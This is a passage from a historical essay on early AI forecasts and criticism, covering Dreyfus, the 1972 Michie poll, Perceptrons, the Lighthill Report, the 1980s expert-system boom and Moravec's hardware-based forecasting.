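RAND also published the most thorough early criticism of the field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother, Stuart, who worked there as a computer specialist. Through him, according to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began by comparing the field's claims with its results. He found early progress followed by unexpected difficulty in four areas:

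| Area | Early result | Position by 1965, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion | No chess program could play at amateur level |
| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* | Newell had admitted in 1962 that most problems in organising such programs were still not fully solved |
| Translation | A mechanical dictionary existed by 1954 | After about $16 million of US government money, programs still could not choose the right word from its context |
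| Pattern recognition | Programs learned to recognise hand-printed letters | A machine to read a whole printed page, promised in 1957 for about 1959, was not in sight |

Dreyfus also traced how a modest claim about chess had grown as it spread. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that their chess program was not yet fully debugged, but that it was "good in the opening". A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some way into the middle game. At the same conference the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves. Dreyfus was a hostile source, and he could not show that Wiener had relied on the 1958 paper. Even so, the most confident statements came from people who had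 not built the program, as one would expect from the certainty trough.

Dreyfus then argued that the difficulties all arose because the programs of the time left out ways in which people process information. He thought three of these were fundamental.

Dreyfus called the first fringe consciousness. He quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud, notices that an enemy rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out", and accepted that computers could do it. But the player had not found the rook by checking every piece. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player had taken in the whole board at the edge of his attention, and that this had drawn him to the part worth examining. A program without this ability must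 either search everything, and run into the combinatorial explosion, or use crude rules that sometimes throw away the best move.

Dreyfus called the second ability essence/accident discrimination, meaning that a person sees which features of a problem matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its way through logic problems by ignoring minor details. To make it work, they had sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought the programmers had supplied the insight that the program was supposed to explain.

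The third was ambiguity tolerance. When a word has several meanings, a listener can usually tell from the situation which one is intended, without going through a list of the possibilities. Dreyfus thought that a program had to go through the list, and that the context needed to settle the meaning was itself open to interpretation.

Dreyfus concluded that programmers could handle only two of four kinds of intelligent activity, and that progress in the others would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. That conclusion was too strong. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through vast numbers of possible moves, so winning at chess did not require the human method. Language models now choose words from context on digital computers, though they do it by learning from enormous numbers of examples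 rather than by following rules of the kind that Newell and Simon wrote down. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when the rest of the paper shows that he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Much of his case holds up if it is read as a claim about those methods.

### How the field answered

Brey reports that Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's paper vigorously. Papert replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist, and he called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle. Papert also mentioned that some people had told him not to bother defending Simon, saying that others in the field really had made false claims.

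Papert's first point is sound if the question is whether machines can ever do these things, but it has less force against Dreyfus's doubts about the timetable. A critic can reject a ten-year forecast by showing that nobody has a method that seems likely to work in that time, without proving that the goal is impossible. Papert's point also applies to the optimists, whose inability to imagine a serious obstacle did not prove that there was none.

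Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, because he had little hope of a useful critique of AI from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, and because some of the histories he had read described Dreyfus as badly misinformed. After reading the original paper, he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He found that the field had mostly ignored the paper, and that the replies often misrepresented it in ways that anyone could detect by checking the text. He never published the detailed defence of this verdict he considered writing, and he admitted that, knowing what came next, he could not read the paper as someone in 1965 would have. But the historical part of Dreyfus's case could be checked without hindsight, since anyone at the time could have compared the promised page reader or chess champion with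 the programs that existed.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had made a weaker case against AI in a 1961 book. He claimed that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser objects that the brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, and that Taube never explained why a machine could not do the same. Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because words in different languages do not match one to one. This was close to Dreyfus's point about context, but Taube gave almost no reason why computers must lack intuition. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, then acknowledged programs that had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser gave up on the book after four chapters. A researcher in 1961 who judged the sceptics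 by Taube could reasonably have dismissed them.

Muehlhauser also tried to estimate what he would have believed in the early 1960s. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. These are guesses, but they fit the documents, since the reasons for doubt were in print but took some effort to find.

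### The poll of 1972

The earliest known poll of the field on human-level machines dates from 1972. Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). The 67 respondents were computer scientists from Britain and the United States who worked on machine intelligence or something closely related. They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie published the answers as a graph, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a clearer table that Firschein and colleagues printed in the same year. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

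| Answer in 1972 | Share | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 | Wrong |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Wrong |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None | Right that it would take more than 50 years |

Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, remarked in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong. Only the first deadline had passed by then. The second passed in 2022, so about 59% of the answers have now proved wrong, assuming that no machine had reached adult human level by that year. Few researchers would dispute that assumption, since those in the 2023 survey still placed HLMI in the future.

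The remaining 42% said that human-level machines were more than 50 years away, and they were right. But this was a cautious answer, which someone could have given whether they expected such machines in 2023 or in 2500.

Grace put the median at fifty years, which was longer than in almost all later surveys up to 2015. But the poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have had to choose 50. The percentages show only that the middle respondent expected more than 20 years and no more than 50, or a date between 1992 and 2022. Even the early end of that range is 12 years after Simon's deadline of 1980.

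### "Takeover"

The poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than make it wither.

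So a large minority of computer scientists took the risk seriously half a century ago. It is hard to say more, because Michie does not report how many people skipped the question, and the three words have no probabilities attached. One respondent might call a 5% risk substantial and another negligible. The question also asked about an "ultimate" takeover, so someone who expected human-level machines in two centuries could still have answered "substantial". The answers therefore can't be compared with those from modern surveys that ask for a percentage.

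Michie described a more practical worry in the same article. In June 1972 a working party that met at Lake Como with the Rockefeller Foundation's support had discussed computer networks that would run telephones, traffic, banking and hospitals. It warned that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled, and suggested procedures for auditing computer programs as one remedy.

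### What a poll from 1972 can show about 1960

The poll has serious gaps. Michie warned that there was no objective basis for predicting progress and that he could only record samples of opinion. He did not explain how the 67 people were chosen or how many others declined. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research project on AI forecasting, adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Grace counts 63 respondents to Michie's 67, perhaps because some people skipped the question about dates. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Still, 63 answers are far more than the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 that Grace found in the main collection of published predictions.

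A more basic objection is that the poll came too late to show what researchers believed in 1960. By 1972 Simon's deadline for a chess champion had passed, and machine translation had failed so badly that Michie called the field a graveyard of well-financed projects. Respondents who named a distant date may have been far more hopeful in 1960. Good postponed his own date during those years, and Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very start. If 27% still expected human-level machines within 20 years after these setbacks, the share in 1960 was probably higher. Some researchers may also have lost faith and left the field by 1972, in which case those who remained would have been more hopeful than the original group as a whole was by then.

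The poll therefore cannot show how many researchers agreed with Simon when he made his forecasts. The best evidence for those years is the 1961 panel and the Delphi study, which both record disagreement among informed people. The poll is much better evidence about 1970, when Darrach wrote in *Life* that other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years, and that all of them agreed a machine with average human intelligence would come. Two years later, about three quarters of the poll's respondents expected it to take more than 20 years. Opinion may have shifted somewhat, but Darrach probably spoke mainly to optimists or reported them carelessly. Even he mentioned that many computer scientists regarded talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla", which people who quote his article usually leave out.

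## Why did confidence fall between 1966 and the late 1970s?

Researchers who stop naming dates for human-level machines, or who put them off until the next century, are in effect making a forecast too. It can rest on evidence or on the mood of the time, just as Simon's twenty-year forecast could. Histories of AI usually trace the loss of confidence to three documents: a 1966 US committee report on machine translation, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The *Lighthill Report*, a survey of AI that the main funder of British university science published with comments by four other scientists, was the only one of the three to deal with machine intelligence in general.

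### Machine translation in 1966

By the mid-1960s, the US agencies that funded machine translation wanted to know what their funding had achieved. According to the historian Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a panel to investigate, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs sceptic who had argued with McCarthy and Minsky in 1961.

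The committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". Muehlhauser quotes this from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Anyone could check whether such a translation existed. The forecast that none would appear soon was cautious, because it covered only one task and the near future, and it proved right. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that nothing since the report had shaken the committee's conclusion.

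Many readers decided that the whole effort had been worthless. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had followed work on language since the 1950s, disagreed in his comment on Lighthill's survey. He accepted that machine translation was a technological failure, but said its researchers had learned early that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Stuart Sutherland, a Sussex psychologist who also commented on the survey, had described this as a recent insight from AI research.

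Russell and Norvig write that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee had recommended further support for the study of language by computer, and it had not considered whether machines could reason. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) continued to fund the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously.

### What a single-layer network cannot compute

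*Perceptrons* was about the machine that had brought Frank Rosenblatt so much publicity in the late 1950s. A perceptron had a grid of input points, a layer of association units that each received signals from some of the points, and output units that added up what the association units sent them. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, a training procedure changed the weights of the connections to the output units. Training changed only this one layer of connections, so people call the machine a single-layer network.

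The smallest task that shows its limits is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that the inputs go straight to an output unit, which multiplies them by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and gives 1 if the total is above a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, the weights and the threshold would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *θ* ≥ 0.
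- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

If both weights are above *θ*, their sum is above 2*θ*, which is at least *θ* because *θ* is not negative. The sum is therefore above *θ*, and the last condition fails. No weights meet all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In an example from *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), each input has a weight of 1 and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then sends −2 to the output unit.

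| Inputs | Sent by the inputs | Sent by the hidden unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units could do this. But a person chose the weights in the example, and nobody then had a reliable way for a network with hidden units to learn its weights from training data.

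In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied how many input points a single association unit would have to be connected to for a perceptron to perform a given task. People often reduce the book to XOR, but in a real perceptron one unit connected to both inputs could handle XOR by itself. For parity, which means telling whether the number of active points is odd or even, they proved that at least one unit would need a connection to every point on the grid. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had 400 input points, and each of its association units could be connected to at most 40. Connecting a unit to all 400 would have defeated the purpose of the design, which was to combine many simple local observations.

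They found a similar problem with connectedness, or telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Some broken figures become whole if you change either the left end or the right end, but not if you change both. When each unit takes input from only a small area, the machine has to add up the evidence from the two ends separately, so it runs into the same contradiction as with XOR. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily and needed very little memory for connectedness.

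Perceptron researchers replied that people are bad at these tasks too. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a page has 47 or 48 dots on it. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell, also complained in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had treated an early design, which he called a "temporary handhold", as the finished one. He said perceptron researchers had always meant to go on to networks with more layers.

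### How a limited proof became a general verdict

Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only single-layer networks. For networks with more layers, they offered a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". Yet many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this". He told the story as a fairy tale in which one of two sister sciences wants the other dead so that she can keep ARPA's money for herself. Neural networks had come back by 1988, and both men had reason to play down their part. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those".

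According to Olazaran, who interviewed people involved in the dispute, two of the main neural network groups had already left the field in the mid-1960s, before the publication of the book blamed for ending it. Bernard Widrow's group moved to signal processing, where he did well, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to robots and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, kept working on neural networks. He was building a machine called Tobermory, which he hoped would see a mouse run across the room and describe it aloud, but the Office of Naval Research would fund only his smaller projects.

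By the time *Perceptrons* came out, few people were left to answer it. Researchers in symbolic AI had ARPA's backing, the best access to digital computers and a growing number of students. Block's reply listed much promising work on networks with several layers, but he had no working system to compare with theirs. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of "specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for the symbolic approach. Their argument was partly circular, because one reason competitors were absent was that they had lost their grants. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the accepted story of the book was a product of symbolic AI's rise and helped to make symbolic AI legitimate.

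Olazaran explains well why the verdict spread, but he gives the technical problem too little weight. He belongs to a school of sociology which holds that scientists can always read a result in more than one way, and that a dispute is never settled by technical superiority, which is only attributed to the winning side afterward. But the lack of a training procedure was a real obstacle. Block himself admitted that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult. Researchers who could not train the networks they needed were sensible to leave in 1965. They had much less reason to believe that nobody would ever train them, and in the 1980s researchers showed that back-propagation could.

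### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's opinion. He wrote it in July 1972 after two months of reading and talking to people. He divided the field into three parts. He approved of two, advanced automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system, although both had achieved less than people had hoped. The third part was a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. It included most general work on language, vision and problem solving, whether or not anyone built a robot, and he thought it had failed.

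Lighthill noted that after 25 years of work, chess programs played like an experienced English club amateur. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, succeeded because its programmers had given it detailed knowledge of chemistry. Lighthill concluded that programs did well when people built in knowledge of a narrow subject, and badly when they were supposed to be general. He attributed the poor results of general programs mainly to the combinatorial explosion.

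Lighthill also discussed the best counterexample of the day, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a typed conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their optimism. He admired the program but pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse slowly about a few blocks, and he expected the same methods to fail in a wider world.

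Lighthill also argued that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which provided no evidence about machine intelligence. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

Lighthill himself forecast that over the next 25 years automation and brain research would make substantial progress and drift apart, while the work bridging them would lose prestige and then money. He considered a general-purpose program "as remote as ever", and reported that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect one in the twentieth century. But some able and respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

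Lighthill was right about general intelligence and his correspondents were wrong. He was also largely right that AI would break up, since by the 1990s researchers in speech, vision and robotics worked mostly in separate communities. But he was too pessimistic about handwriting. By the late 1990s banks were using multi-layer neural networks to read handwritten cheques, so the period's pessimism about those networks was also wrong for this task.

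### The replies to Lighthill

Lighthill's scheme had three parts, A, B and C, and Sutherland thought B should stand for basic research. He saw its aim as finding the principles behind intelligent behaviour, and thought the other two parts depended on it for ideas and trained people. He did not think the missed forecasts mattered in judging what researchers had achieved. He said nobody could yet know how much good heuristics would help with the combinatorial explosion. But he also thought much of British AI was about seven years behind the American laboratories.

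Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, questioned Lighthill's methods. Lighthill thanked some fifty people in his survey, including McCarthy and Minsky, but Michie wrote that Lighthill had only read the leading Americans and had not asked for their opinions. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots. Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight and not as an end in itself. Michie had a laboratory to protect, but most of his points were factual claims that others could check.

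In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974), McCarthy replied, like Sutherland, that Lighthill had left no room for AI's main scientific work, the study of problem solving whether a brain or a machine does it. He said AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that "heuristic" usually meant a way of reducing it. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems as a triumph of conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that they relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would take AI. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, and he lost.

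McCarthy also conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" so far. Every so often, he wrote, someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the relevant knowledge. For two of these schemes, Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and the later PLANNER, this belief had led to published predictions of what computers would do by certain dates. The inventors were mistaken about the schemes, so the dates were wrong. Their belief was a bridging assumption, and McCarthy had watched colleagues make it.

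Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill and wanted to drop the term "artificial intelligence". Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought AI was valuable mainly for what it taught about the human mind. The five critics and commentators were arguing about whether the research was worth funding, and none of them defended an early date for human-level machines.

The overview printed with the archived copy of the symposium describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended its support at all but two universities. Haigh writes that the Council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, a negative verdict was likely whatever the state of AI, and the verdict alone is weak evidence. Lighthill's examples deserve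 more weight because readers could check them.

### Pressures from outside the laboratory

In the United States, research funding became harder to get for reasons unrelated to AI's results. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much influence over university research. The Mansfield Amendment restricted the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military purpose. Olazaran connects it with the defence budget for 1970, while Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. At least some effects were felt by July 1971, when a Cornell colleague paying tribute to Rosenblatt called him a victim of the amendment and said that his grants had "melted like summer snow".

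Before the change, ARPA gave large sums to a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition and didn't require particular results. Under the new rules, researchers had to show what the military would get, and a narrow program that would be useful in three years was easier to justify than a machine with general intelligence at some unknown date. Researchers could therefore stop talking about human-level machines without changing their minds about when such machines would arrive.

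Scientists' social responsibility was another concern of the period. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, condemned his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question what their work would do to humanity. The book may have damaged the field's standing, but it gave nobody a reason to change a forecast, because it was about what computers ought to do, which has little bearing on when they will be able to do it.

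In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) studied the archives of the 1972 meeting at Lake Como, where Michie, McCarthy and eight others discussed the dangers of intelligent machines. They worried, for example, that political megalomaniacs might use such machines, but decided it was too early to act. Powell calls this disingenuous and argues that threats to their funding were part of the motive. In the 1960s, researchers' incentives had mostly favoured predicting early dates. If Powell is right, they had a new incentive to describe human-level machines as far away, because distant dangers would not require immediate rules.

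### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Many popular accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Historians disagree, partly because they measure different things.

| Historian | Judgement | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | "A dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973 | Critical reports and cancelled grants |
| Crevier | By the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than ten years before | Progress towards general intelligence |
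| Nilsson | "Boomtimes" from about 1975 to 1985 | Total funding and useful applications |
| Haigh | Steady growth throughout the 1970s | The number of people interested in AI |

Haigh tracks the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. It roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Annual growth therefore rose from about 19% to about 23% in what were supposed to be the worst years. The parent society grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, when the field was supposedly in its golden age.

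A person can easily join an interest group without having any research money. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories used to large ARPA contracts may have suffered. Their staff and graduates later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people may have come to believe that the whole field suffered. Memories differ even among people from those laboratories. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, recalled "explosive growth". By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

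Haigh makes a good case that interest in AI did not collapse, and Nilsson's view that applications kept overall funding up supports this. But neither shows that people still expected human-level machines soon. AI researchers lowered their ambitions even as the field grew, turning from general problem solvers to programs with extensive knowledge of one subject.

### "Five to 500 years"

Few researchers replaced the old dates with new ones. McCarthy gave the best-known estimate in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. The next year he gave the same range for domestic robots, which suggests he was using it partly as a figure of speech.

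These are the earliest examples that Muehlhauser found, but McCarthy was already giving the range in December 1972, while arguing for continued Pentagon support of his Stanford laboratory. This makes Minsky's later claim to have shared the view around 1970 a little more believable. It also suggests that McCarthy believed the range, since a funder would rather hear a date. He gave it because he thought researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. In his view, the field still needed at least one stroke of genius, after which the rest might take only a few years.

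The formula that turns a test score into a date needs a rate of progress, and McCarthy was saying that no such rate existed for ideas nobody had had yet. His range of 5 to 500 years, or 1977 to 2472, is almost impossible to prove wrong, but it still gives some information. If each doubling of the waiting time is equally likely, the midpoint is the square root of 5 × 500, or 50 years, which gives 2022. McCarthy attached no probabilities to his range, so this midpoint is only an illustration, but the middle answer in the 1972 poll of computer scientists was also between 20 and 50 years.

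### How much of the fall followed evidence

The order of events suggests that the famous documents contributed less to the fall in confidence than people suppose. Simon's deadline for a chess champion passed in 1967. By 1970 Good had moved his forecast for an ultraintelligent machine to a later date, and the 1972 poll and McCarthy's range both came before Lighthill's survey appeared in early 1973. Lighthill wrote that most of the researchers he consulted already admitted to being disappointed. They had seen programs fail on larger problems, evidence that forecasters did not have when they set the first dates.

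In the early 1970s, mathematicians gave another reason for doubt by showing that many important problems are NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and a quick method for one would give quick methods for all the others. AI researchers then kept finding, as Haigh recounts, that their own problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were NP-complete or harder. This made it unlikely that one general method would solve everything, as the researchers who proposed the early general schemes had hoped. It didn't prove that intelligent machines were impossible, since a program can do well on the cases that matter and fail on the rest.

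Researchers therefore had good evidence for abandoning their predicted dates in the 1970s and 1980s. They had less evidence for the longer delays that some of them assumed, because the failure of one set of methods shows little about how long a better one will take to find. Dreyfus had run into the same difficulty in 1965, when his sound criticism of the programs of the day led him to doubt digital computers themselves.

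The pessimists went furthest beyond their evidence on neural networks. Funders took a proof about single-layer networks and a guess about multilayer ones as a reason to stop supporting almost all such work, so for years hardly anyone could find out whether the guess was right. Lighthill had noted, in discussing theorem proving, that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancels any gain from faster computers. This is true of programs that search through possibilities, but networks that learn from examples turned out to gain enormously from faster computers. In 1973 nobody could train a network large enough to show this.

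## Did the boom of the 1980s bring new forecasts of human-level machines?

By the early 1980s AI was attracting money and attention again, which makes the decade a useful test of whether forecasters follow the mood of their time or the evidence. If they simply follow the mood, a boom should bring more forecasts of HLMI and earlier dates. Forecasters who follow the evidence should change their dates only when the boom's products show something about general intelligence.

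### A program that checked computer orders

The boom began with expert systems. Their builders questioned a specialist about one narrow job and wrote down the answers as "if this is so, do that" rules. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the best known of these systems, R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Customers ordered Digital's machines in many combinations of parts, and someone had to make sure that each order was complete and its parts would fit together. One rule might add a controller if an order included a disk drive but nothing to run it. R1 applied the rules that matched the order until it had a complete configuration.

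According to Russell and Norvig, as quoted by Muehlhauser, R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Few other expert systems saved as much. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and saved about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 per system.

R1 worked because a computer has a limited number of parts. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988), David Waltz of Brandeis University and the computer maker Thinking Machines used the rule that birds can fly to show why other subjects are harder. Someone has to add exceptions for penguins and ostriches, then for dead birds, birds with their feet in cement, and birds trained with electric shocks not to fly. The list has no end, so nobody could get from R1 to general intelligence just by writing more rules. Waltz saw no way to extend the traditional methods of AI to humanlike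 intelligence.

### Japan's ten-year plan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Other countries feared falling behind. The United States set up a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's survey. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving vehicles. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

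The planners who aimed for "intelligent computers" by 1991 mainly wanted computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of facts and that people could use in ordinary language, which is far less than doing every human task. Their plan is still the best sign that the boom produced forecasts of HLMI, because it sounds like one with a ten-year lead time. But it was also a bid for leadership in the computer industry, so it was closer to a promise made to attract support than to a technical estimate.

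### The warning of 1984

In 1984, while investment was still growing, the main American AI association held a panel discussion on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the transcript. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1), asked the audience to imagine that within five years DARPA's vehicles had failed to run, the Fifth Generation had made no progress, every start-up had collapsed and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think that it, or even a milder version, was likely.

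Later accounts have changed the story. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Minsky was not on the panel. Schank was, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that large companies would set up AI groups with hardly any trained staff, lose patience with them and complain to the top of the Defense Department.

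Schank also told the audience that around 1974, when his colleague Eugene Charniak warned him that he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and he now thought that even fifty years might not be enough. He didn't list the tasks, so this was not a forecast of HLMI, but one of the best-known people in the field had moved his date much later during a boom.

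Another speaker, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, remembered that five years earlier AI people had talked about cloning the human mind. If he was right, researchers had talked more boldly around 1979, before most of the money arrived.

Other panellists were less worried about funding. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would make funders withdraw, and said he was often more ambitious for a system than the people who might pay for it. When someone asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some makers of AI computers and expert systems to fail. When asked whether DARPA might drop a programme as it had dropped speech research in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil".

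Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about DARPA. *AI winter* recounts that the market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and that the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Expert systems declined until about 1993, and the original goals of the Fifth Generation quietly disappeared. Much of what Drew McDermott had called unlikely happened, roughly on the schedule he had imagined.

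### Three forecasts in 22 years

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems. His most direct evidence is that AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions, includes only three individual forecasts of HLMI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Waltz. All three rest on trends in computing power rather than on the success of expert systems.

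The count of three could easily change, and Muehlhauser found several forecasts that the collection lacks. Some people also expressed hopes without giving dates. In 1982 *Fortune* opened an article by asking whether AI researchers were close to a breakthrough that would rank with the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser calls this a hook, because most of the article describes how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It ends by saying that computer thought would need many more years to rise "above the idiot level". Two years later the same journalist wrote that expert systems were no more intelligent than many conventional programs. He cited Minsky and Schank, who thought these systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

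Some investors expected far more. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system already held everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody could do this yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

Investors were excited, but many researchers who remembered the 1960s were wary. The boom did not bring a wave of forecasts with early dates for HLMI, so money and publicity alone are not enough to produce one. But the test is limited, because researchers may have kept quiet about HLMI because their own community was cautious. They also had little to gain from talking about it, since a forecast for thirty years ahead does not help to sell a product next year.

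### How to read a date off the price of computing

Moravec and Waltz could forecast without expert systems because they started from the brain. Let *B* be the computing power of the brain, *c* the power of an affordable machine in year *t*, and *T* the time it takes for computing power at a given price to double. Then

date = *t* + *T* × log₂(*B* / *c*)

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated *B* from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

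1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, so it makes about 10 million detections of edges or motion a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

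In 2000, a computer costing a few thousand dollars could run at about 1,000 MIPS. It had to become 100,000 times as powerful, which takes 16.6 doublings. Moravec's essay gives three doubling rates for different periods.

| Doubling time | When computers improved at this speed | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
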